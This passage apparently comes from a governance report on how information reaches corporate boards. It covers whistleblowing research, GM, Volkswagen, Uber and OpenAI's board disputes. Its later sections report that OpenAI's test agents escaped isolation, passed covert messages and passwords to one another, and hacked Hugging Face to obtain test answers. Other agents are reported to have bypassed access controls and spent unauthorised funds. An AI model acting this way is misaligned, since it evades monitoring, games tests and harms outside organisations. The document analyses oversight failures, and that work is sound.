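*Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?* (Kim and Lu, 2015) studied the four highest-ranking executives below the chief executive. At companies that had to change their boards, the share of these executives appointed during the current chief executive's tenure rose, and the new appointees were more likely to have worked or studied at the same places as the chief executive, or belonged to the same organisations. This did not happen where the chief executive's social ties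 to the independent directors had increased. Kim and Lu suggested that chief executives who faced a less friendly board surrounded themselves with loyal colleagues, who would be less likely to leak information to the directors.

That fits the model, but the evidence is indirect, because Kim and Lu did not observe what anyone told a board. Chief executives also have innocent reasons to promote people they know. At companies whose business outsiders found hard to understand, closer ties among executives were associated with better performance.

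The same rule produced some evidence against the model. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, studied 1,849 companies and found that those forced to add independent directors generally became more open. Their main measure was the part of the gap between a stock's buying and selling prices that reflects traders' fear of dealing with someone better informed. The proportion of independent directors typically rose by 18 percentage points, and that part of the gap shrank by about 6%. Managers also published forecasts more often, but the forecasts became less precise where managers seemed well protected from their boards, for example because they owned a lot of stock.

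Both findings could be true, since a company can publish more forecasts while its executives become more careful about what they tell the board. Armstrong and colleagues measured public information, which doesn't include news of an unrecalled defect until somebody exposes it.

The most direct test is a survey reported in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles* (Adams, 2009). It went to all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of Sweden's listed companies, and 628 replied, including 502 directors. Directors whose chief executive often asked them for advice were more likely to say that management had given them enough information about a recent strategic decision. Those who spent more of their time evaluating management took less part in discussions. This is what the model predicts, although chief executives may instead be choosing to ask the best-informed directors for advice.

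A larger difficulty is that directors can't tell how much they haven't heard. On average, directors rated whether they had received enough information at 4.8 out of 6, but Theranos's directors might have given Holmes a similar score in 2014. The survey is better evidence of whether directors feel included than of whether anyone is hiding a problem from them.

Adams describes work by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, who found that adding outside directors hurt the performance of companies that outsiders found hard to understand. Makers of complicated technology would usually be in this group. Kim and Lu say the same work implies that forcing boards to be more independent helps shareholders at companies that are easier to understand. But profits are a poor measure here, because a board that is doing its job well may lower them by insisting on an expensive recall.

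None of these studies measured news about safety. They give good reason to doubt that independence alone keeps directors well informed, but little reason to think that friendlier directors would hear more about dangerous products. Friendly directors may also be less ready to act on what they hear. For example, a friendly board that hears of 60% of serious problems and acts on half of those would deal with 30% of all serious problems, while a tough board that hears of only 40% but acts on 90% of those would deal with 36%.

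### Who exposes wrongdoing

A separate reporting channel avoids the difficulty in the model, because the board no longer depends on the chief executive's willingness to share information. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) shows who might use one. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. The researchers read roughly 800 news articles on each case to work out who first brought it to light, which was not always the person the press called the whistleblower.

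Most of their analysis covers 152 cases in which someone other than the company's managers or directors exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and the media and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%, though they are the two groups with a formal duty to look for accounting fraud. Employees and industry regulators often come across the evidence during their ordinary work, whereas outside investigators have to look for it.

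Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pressured them to leave or significantly changed their duties. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. These figures probably understate the retaliation a typical employee would face, since those who expected the worst treatment would have kept quiet. The legal protection that Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had no detectable effect on how often employees exposed fraud, which is a bad sign for the AI laws that now offer similar protection.

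Paying whistleblowers seems to have worked better. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. But the rewards go to people who sue on the government's behalf, not to those who inform the board. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research suggesting that very large payouts can delay repairs by discouraging people from raising a problem inside the company.

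Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) examined lawsuits by whistleblowers who accused companies of defrauding the government. Only half of the whistleblowers had first reported the problem internally. Whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at poorly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Internal channels therefore seem to give directors the least information at poorly governed companies, where they need it most.

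### Hotlines, auditors and safety officers

The best data on hotlines come from NAVEX Global, a company that runs them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses its records to analyse nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies. Of these reports, 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment, 8.1% concerned workplace safety, and only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which the law requires these systems. So employees do use hotlines for matters that companies aren't legally required to cover.

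Companies that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), an earlier summary of the two researchers' work based on somewhat fewer companies, compares companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use. That is roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its hotline more than five in six others do. The company with more hotline use had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% for lawsuits and 20.4% for settlements.

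Companies with busier hotlines faced fewer lawsuits, which suggests that managers used the reports to fix problems. If reports mainly reflected how much was going wrong, these companies should have faced more lawsuits. But they also tended to be older and more profitable, and companies that encourage reporting may be better run in other ways. The study can't separate the hotline's effect from that of good management.

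These reports went to management, which is the more serious limitation for a board. A hotline can reduce lawsuits even if the directors learn nothing from it. Workplace safety also mostly concerns danger to employees, not to customers.

Evidence on outside auditors shows that it matters a lot who can dismiss the person reporting a problem. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14% to 15% of auditors when somebody else exposed the client's fraud. Until 2002 a company's managers usually chose its auditor. Congress then gave that job to the board's audit committee, and a new professional standard made auditors more responsible for finding fraud. The share of exposed frauds that auditors brought to light rose from 6% to 24%. Some of the increase probably came from general alarm after Enron collapsed, but it suggests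 that people who monitor a company find more problems when finding them is clearly their job.

The evidence on safety officers who report to the board is less direct. An officer whom the chief executive appoints, pays and can dismiss is in a similar position to the executives in Kim and Lu's study. Kim and Lu also cite related work they did with a colleague, which found that companies were more likely to commit fraud, and less likely to be caught, when more of the top executives owed their jobs to the chief executive. Reporting directly to the board is more useful if the directors also control the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal.

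### How much a second route adds

In the earlier calculation, an ordinary reporting route with six handovers delivered about 26% of bad news to the board. Suppose the company adds a separate channel that delivers 50%, and that the two routes succeed or fail independently. The board misses a problem only if both fail:

1 − (0.74 × 0.50) = 0.63.

The board now hears of 63% of serious defects, so hearing nothing about a product is stronger evidence that the product is sound. If one product in ten is defective, the chance that a product the board has heard nothing about is defective falls from 7.6% to 3.9%.

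The gain is smaller if both routes end with the same person. Suppose the last of the six handovers is the chief executive's decision whether to tell the board, and that the hotline's reports also go to the chief executive. If 33% of bad news reaches the chief executive through the first five handovers and 50% through the hotline, 66% arrives by at least one route. The chief executive then makes a single decision about whether to tell the board of each problem, however the news arrived.

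| Chance that the chief executive tells the board | Ordinary route alone | With a hotline to the chief executive | With a hotline to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 53% | 63% |
| 20% | 7% | 13% | 53% |

It makes only a modest difference whether hotline reports go to the board or to the chief executive if the chief executive is fairly open. When the chief executive is secretive, however, sending reports to the board raises the share of problems it hears about from 7% to 53%, while sending them to the chief executive barely raises it. A company that doesn't know which kind of chief executive it has should therefore send the reports to the directors. But part-time directors can't read thousands of complaints about harassment and expenses, so somebody has to sort them, and if that person works for the chief executive, the hotline is no longer separate from management.

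The 50% figure also depends on people recognising the danger, so it is more plausible for a case like Volkswagen's, where many people knew what was wrong, than for one like GM's in 2005.

### What GM, Volkswagen and Uber changed

In March 2014 GM appointed Jeff Boyer to a new post in charge of vehicle safety, with instructions to regularly update Barra, other senior managers and the board. But he reported directly to the head of vehicle engineering, not to the directors. In April GM started Speak Up for Safety, a programme for employees to report possible dangers, and in June the board created its risk committee.

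GM recalled about 30 million vehicles worldwide in 2014, far more than usual. The increase is consistent with defects no longer getting lost, but it is weak evidence for any particular reform. Many of the recalls came before the risk committee existed, GM was under pressure from Congress and its regulator, and recalls across the American car industry also reached a record that year. In 2018, after GM had spent three years under an outside monitor, a court dismissed the criminal charges against it, which means that GM had kept to its agreement with prosecutors. A better measure of the reforms would be the time between an engineer's first report of a serious defect and the board's first discussion of it, before and after 2014.

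Even a well-informed company can decide not to act. From 2016 GM repeatedly asked its regulator to excuse it from recalling millions of trucks and sport-utility vehicles with airbags made by Takata, whose inflators had exploded and killed people in other cars. GM argued that the version in its vehicles was safe. The regulator refused in November 2020, and GM recalled the vehicles. The dispute was public, so nobody needed a hotline to learn about the problem.

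Volkswagen had less choice about its reforms, because its plea agreement required an outside monitor. Larry Thompson, a former US deputy attorney general, held the role for about three years from 2017. Such a monitor is a strong separate channel, because he also reports to the prosecutors and the company can't simply dismiss him. In September 2020 Thompson certified that Volkswagen had a compliance programme reasonably designed to prevent and detect violations. His certification is an informed judgement about the programme's design and operation, but it doesn't measure how much bad news reaches the supervisory board.

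Volkswagen had also tried an internal solution in January 2016, when it gave Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, a former judge, a new seat on the management board with responsibility for integrity and legal affairs. She left after thirteen months because she and the company disagreed about her responsibilities, and Volkswagen appointed a successor. Her departure shows that little can be learned from the announcement of a new post, though it doesn't prove that Volkswagen resisted reform.

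In June 2017, Uber's board adopted all of the recommendations from Holder's law firm, including an independent chair, more independent directors, a stronger audit committee and a committee to oversee ethics and culture. Most of the recommendations dealt with how Uber treated its employees, not with the safety of its vehicles.

Nine months later, in March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Five days earlier Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, had emailed executives and lawyers to warn that the cars were often in accidents and that some of the drivers seemed poorly trained. It is unclear whether any director saw the email. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention but also found that the unit had an inadequate safety culture. Uber had had little time to carry out the recommendations,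 and Miller's warning had had only five days to reach the board. Still, the case suggests that reforms aimed at harassment complaints don't automatically help an engineer or a test manager worried about a machine.

At Uber, the separate channel with the clearest result was the Special Matters Committee, through which the board learned of the 2016 data breach. Its lawyers could question employees and collect documents without going through Kalanick. But it was a temporary inquiry into a chief executive the directors already distrusted, and most boards would not start one while they still believed what their executives told them.

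## What OpenAI's executives told its board and safety bodies

In 2023, OpenAI's outside directors stopped trusting the chief executive, Sam Altman, but unlike Uber's directors they acted without a full inquiry. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed him, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman had his job back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him then left the board.

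This board was strong on paper. A non-profit controlled the business, so investors could not elect the non-profit's directors, and Altman had no voting control. Three of the four directors who dismissed him were outside directors: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. The fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist.

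### What Altman allegedly kept from the directors

Toner gave the fullest public account in May 2024, in an interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that nobody told the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that the directors learned about it from Twitter. The new board's leaders later played down the release's importance but did not deny this. The omission may have been innocent, because few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular.

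Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes. *The Wall Street Journal* reported an example in March 2025, in an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*. The Deployment Safety Board was an internal body of OpenAI and Microsoft staff that reviewed certain models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman reportedly told the directors that this body had approved three somewhat controversial features of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

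This is the most serious of the complaints because it describes a false statement to directors about a safety review. Toner asked for the records, which Theranos's directors failed to do. But the account comes from a journalist's reporting, not from testimony or a published document, and it doesn't show whether Altman lied or was mistaken about which features had passed.

At about the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. According to Hagey, the outside directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had mentioned the test there. Microsoft told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that the tests had not used GPT-4, then acknowledged that some had, and that the safety board had approved them only afterwards.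 The missed review is well established, but Altman's reason for not mentioning it is less clear. He may have been hiding it, or he may have thought it was Microsoft's mistake and already dealt with.

The fourth complaint concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies and which Altman legally owned. Toner said that he had not told the directors he owned it, even though he constantly presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. Hagey reported that the board began asking about the fund in summer 2023, after a director overheard a conversation about it at a dinner party. OpenAI said that it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was always temporary and he had no financial interest in the fund. Altman gave up control of it in 2024. If OpenAI's account is right, he did not profit from the fund,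 but the directors still needed to know about it to judge whether he had a conflict of interest.

In all four cases, the directors learned the facts from a source other than their chief executive, or by checking what he had told them. They could not know how many other things they had missed. Toner said that by the end they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, which is a good reason to dismiss a chief executive even if no single omission was very serious.

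### Sworn testimony

Sutskever gave the first detailed testimony in October 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. He confirmed that he had written a memo for the outside directors in 2023 accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had not sent it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. But much of the memo relied on screenshots and accounts from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved.

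Musk's suit accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026), and went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 6 May, jurors watched a video of Murati's sworn testimony. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, 2026). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

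Hagey had described what seems to be the same episode a year earlier, and reported that Murati had checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying this. That makes Murati's testimony more credible, since she did not simply assume that Altman was wrong. But she has since founded a competing AI company, which gives her some reason to present OpenAI badly. Even if Altman's statement was false, he may not have lied, because he could have misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer.

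Murati's testimony may matter as much as direct evidence that Altman misled the board. If Altman could exempt a model from review by telling a colleague that the lawyers had agreed, the Deployment Safety Board would never have examined it, and directors who asked for all of that body's findings would have learned nothing about the model. The testimony does not directly show that Altman misled the board, because Murati was an executive, not a director.

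Murati also testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. Yet she supported his return in 2023 because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Her support is therefore poor evidence that she trusted him. The same is probably true of many employees who demanded his return, since they had jobs and valuable shares to protect.

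Fortune (2026) reported that Toner and McCauley also gave evidence at the trial. Toner described a pattern of poor candour. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* listed the India test among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman, along with complaints from employees, including Sutskever and Murati, about his conflict-averse management. These complaints suggest a milder explanation for some of the inconsistencies. A manager who dislikes conflict may tell each person what they want to hear, although this would leave the directors no better informed.

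The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict was a clear victory for Altman, but Musk had sued over OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his directors or Murati.

### Altman's reply and the WilmerHale review

Altman said in May 2024 that he very significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events, but he declined to refute it line by line. In a January 2025 blog post, he called his dismissal a "big failure of governance by well-meaning people", including himself.

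Altman has given a fuller answer about one related dispute. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with its competitor Anthropic's. Altman thought the paper harmed the company and tried to have her removed from the board. Some directors compared what he had told each of them and concluded that he had misrepresented their views to one another to win support. A person familiar with Altman's thinking told *The New Yorker* that Altman had been clumsy but had not tried to manipulate anyone. In March 2024 he publicly apologised for not handling the matter with "more grace and care". By his account, the directors mistook an awkward attempt to settle a dispute for deceit, then dismissed him without asking for his side.

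The main independent check on these accounts was a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Two new directors, board chair Bret Taylor and former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, commissioned it after Altman's return. WilmerHale examined the events that led to his dismissal, reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people, including the former directors and OpenAI's executives.

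OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It found that they were entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined it.

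In an article for *The Economist* that May, Toner and McCauley wrote that senior leaders had privately told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". They also complained that OpenAI had not released WilmerHale's report to its employees or the public.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They said that both women had given the review ample input, and that the review had found that no safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They wrote that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They also said that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

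Their point about ChatGPT is fair, because the release introduced a new way of using an existing model, and directors who worried mainly about dangerous new capabilities had less reason to expect notice of that. Their praise of Altman is weaker evidence, because they could not easily tell what he had left out. They had also just decided to keep him, so they had a reason to defend him.

WilmerHale's finding about safety does not settle whether Altman was candid. Directors who think a product is safe can still dismiss a chief executive because they lost trust in him after he told them something false about a safety review. WilmerHale also found that the old board's public statement, including the phrase about candour, accurately described the directors' reasons, but that only means they believed he had not been candid. The published summary does not mention the three GPT-4 features, the test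 in India or the Startup Fund.

A law firm with 30,000 documents could probably have established what the Deployment Safety Board had approved and what Altman had told the directors about it. GM published its investigator's report, which let outsiders compare the findings with other evidence, but OpenAI has not published one. The public record gives good reason to think that the directors lacked information they should have had about safety reviews, but much less reason to be confident that Altman deliberately deceived them.

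### Warnings about monitoring in 2026

The next dispute was about what employees had told executives. Months before OpenAI's models attacked another company's computers in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported this on 29 September, after its journalists had seen the messages. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The two employees said the company had added no further security measures, according to the article's opening, which Marcus (2026) reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

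The emails are good evidence that a warning reached senior people. The claim that nothing changed depends more on the two employees, who spoke anonymously. After the attack, OpenAI in effect conceded that their concern was sound. According to WIRED, the company said that the monitoring it already used on its released products would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running during the tests.

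This resembles the Volkswagen case, except that OpenAI's executives may have believed the tests were secure enough. It is also unclear whether any director saw the emails. Altman is both chief executive and a director, so if he received the emails, at least one director knew, just as Kalanick knew about Uber's data breach.

### Who knew before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, able to use software and carry out long tasks by themselves. They were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test.

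OpenAI's technical report on the attack, published in August, shows that staff had noticed warning signs from May onwards. The agents had started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to store and supply software packages, and came to use the notes to share passwords and methods of attack. The table shows how the news moved through the company, using the dates in OpenAI's report except in the last row.

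| Date in 2026 | Who found out | What they learned or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team | Saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Linked suspicious network activity to a cybersecurity test and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders | Found that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory, and took it offline |
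| 6 July | Leaders in charge of incident response | Still did not know about the message board or understand its significance |
| 20 July | The security team | Found evidence tying OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| By 24 July | The Safety and Security Committee | Was overseeing the company's review, according to a spokesperson |

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet the next day and took over parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. By OpenAI's account, the responsible leaders still did not know about the message board 41 days after the internal team's observation.

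As at GM, employees seem not to have escalated the problem. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". When WIRED asked why employees had not told him and the other security leaders, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier. The responders in June had a plausible reason not to raise an alarm, because the agents were taking a test that asked them to break into computers, so some strange activity would have seemed normal.

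OpenAI's executives seem to have received a general warning without the specific evidence that supported it. The two employees had told top executives that the monitoring was poor, but other staff who saw agents misbehaving did not get the news to the security leaders. If the executives had ordered better monitoring after the emails, they might have learned about the message board in time.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to present the failure as apparent only in hindsight. OpenAI also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what happened, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report explains how the agents cooperated during the attack, but it covers a period that began after responders had found the compromise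 of Artifactory. It therefore leaves out the weeks in which employees could have reported the warning signs to their superiors.

### When the directors heard

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors and oversees the company's safety decisions. In a post dated 21 July and updated until 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the new restrictions in its research systems and their effects. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that by 24 July a spokesperson was saying the committee oversaw the whole review. So some directors were involved within days of the security team's discovery, far sooner than at any of the four older companies.

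Neither the post nor the detailed timeline in the technical report states when anyone first told a director about the attack, or whether directors knew about the signs in May and June. Directors probably did not hear about the message board through the ordinary reporting route before 6 July, because the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about it themselves. An employee could have told a director outside that route, as happened with the India test, but no public evidence has emerged that anyone did.

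It is also unclear how much the committee's first briefings contained. In its original post, OpenAI described a "highly isolated environment" and said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. It did not mention that responders had found agents abusing the same software in June, or that they had taken it offline on 5 July. The people writing the post may not yet have connected these events. If the committee received the same account in July, it would have lacked the facts it most needed to judge management. But OpenAI may have told the directors much more than it told the public.

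The company has since changed its procedures. Its technical report promised rules on which kinds of model behaviour employees must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. In September it announced that any employee could flag a suspected incident for review and possible publication. An employee who disagrees with reviewers' decision not to disclose an incident can take the matter to senior leadership, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

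These rules would have helped with the message board, because they tell staff that attempts to get around security controls are worth reporting. They would have been little help to the two employees whose emails had already reached top executives. As OpenAI described them, neither set of rules requires anyone to inform a director, although the committee may have its own arrangements for that.

### Incidents that OpenAI disclosed months later

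The Hugging Face attack was one of several incidents. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. In another, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use.

When OpenAI took several months to report an incident, in many cases it did not yet know what had happened. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company added four cases to its list that week, all from June, and that it had discovered three of them only in August or September. It did not find the unauthorised payment of 26 June until September. Executives can't tell a board about an incident nobody has noticed, so this failure differs from the four kinds of upward concealment, and a separate reporting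 channel would not fix it. The remedy is better monitoring, which the two employees had asked for.

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the attack. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email, which it had earlier let her use for recruiting. All three wrote in an open letter that the dismissals were making colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing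 of safety team members*.

Either side could be right about the reasons for the dismissals, since OpenAI has published no evidence and the three former employees have an interest in clearing their names. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other staff from reporting problems, because most employees will not know the details. At GM, Kelley's treatment was enough to silence Oakley.

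### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models they knew to be dangerous. It blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

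According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, over four times the number of incidents it had published a month earlier. The two figures may count different things, since OpenAI's list covers several kinds of misbehaviour and California counted losses of control. The state also says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders.

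Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants a court order against unfair practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI answered that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' behaviour, and pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, the organisations it had notified and its stronger safeguards. It also said the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made the same argument in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

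California has not yet proved these allegations, which it made on "information and belief". The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it, but OpenAI gives a fuller account in its technical report. There it says an alert from its own monitoring on 19 July started the investigation, and that it contacted Hugging Face after finding stolen passwords the next day. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July without naming a culprit. On either account, OpenAI took until about a week after the break-in to recognise what its agents had done.

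OpenAI's argument about other labs is relevant to whether the problem is hard to prevent, but it does not address the complaint that the company withheld details from the state or explain why executives reportedly delayed better monitoring to meet release dates.

The allegations about subpoenas concern what OpenAI told a regulator, and do not show that its executives kept the same information from the board. A company's lawyers may advise it to tell a hostile regulator as little as possible even when it tells its directors everything. Uber's Sullivan misled both a regulator and his chief executive, but the evidence for each came from different documents and witnesses. Evidence of what OpenAI's executives told the board would be in the committee's minutes and briefing papers from May to July 2026, which California could ask for as the case proceeds.

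## What the older cases predict for the boards of AI developers

Former directors' public statements and Elon Musk's lawsuit have revealed a good deal about OpenAI's boardroom. Outsiders know much less about what executives tell the directors of the other large AI developers, but public documents show how able each board is to discover a problem and act on it.

### Five boards compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
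|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the chief executive | The company's board, which the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints | The board, most of whose seats the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills | Alphabet's management can replace DeepMind's head, and Alphabet's board can replace Alphabet's | The board, but Mark Zuckerberg can replace its members | In practice, only Musk |
| Who holds voting control | The Foundation | The trust for most board seats, the founders for the rest | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders | Zuckerberg | Musk |
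| Directors who can judge technical risk | Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, AI researchers on the Foundation's board | Chiefly Dario Amodei, the chief executive | Page and Brin, who trained as computer scientists | Zuckerberg and other technology executives | Little public information |
| Separate channel for safety news | A safety committee of directors | Outside evaluators, who do not answer to the board | None publicly known | None publicly known | None publicly known |

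Sam Altman left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, according to Morris (2024) in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, so the committee can hear safety news without going through him. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee, which Kolter chairs, governs safety and security practices across the company. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* adds that it has final authority over the release of new models.

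Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Unlike Theranos's directors, who could not judge Holmes's answers, he could probably recognise an evasive account of a failed test. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

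Christiano's position has limits. He can attend meetings of the operating company's board but not vote there, and Bret Taylor chairs both that board and the Foundation's. Christiano also advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models, but he has withdrawn from its work on OpenAI and from all its model evaluations. This avoids a conflict of interest but removes one way he might have heard about a problem independently. Authority over releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were taking a test at the time. The committee's wider authority covers such tests, but the committee can use that authority only if somebody tells it what is happening in them.

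Anthropic has a more complicated structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public sale of shares, a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister, Daniela Amodei, is president and chairs the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likened the arrangement to those at Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies. But unlike Zuckerberg, who can replace Meta's whole board, Anthropic's founders can't vote out the directors the trust elects.

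The trust could therefore install directors willing to dismiss Amodei, but in October it did not have the board majority it was entitled to appoint. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed seven board seats, four of them for the trust to fill. One of the four was vacant, which left three directors from the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust's three were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and GM; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. None of them is an AI researcher, so the director best able to judge a technical danger is the executive whom the board oversees. The trust's governing agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how easily shareholders could dissolve the trust.

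According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trustees also had not used their power to request an outside review of the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The research group METR reviewed parts of it anyway. But a trust that lets the company arrange its own reviews depends on managers to choose the reviewer and the questions.

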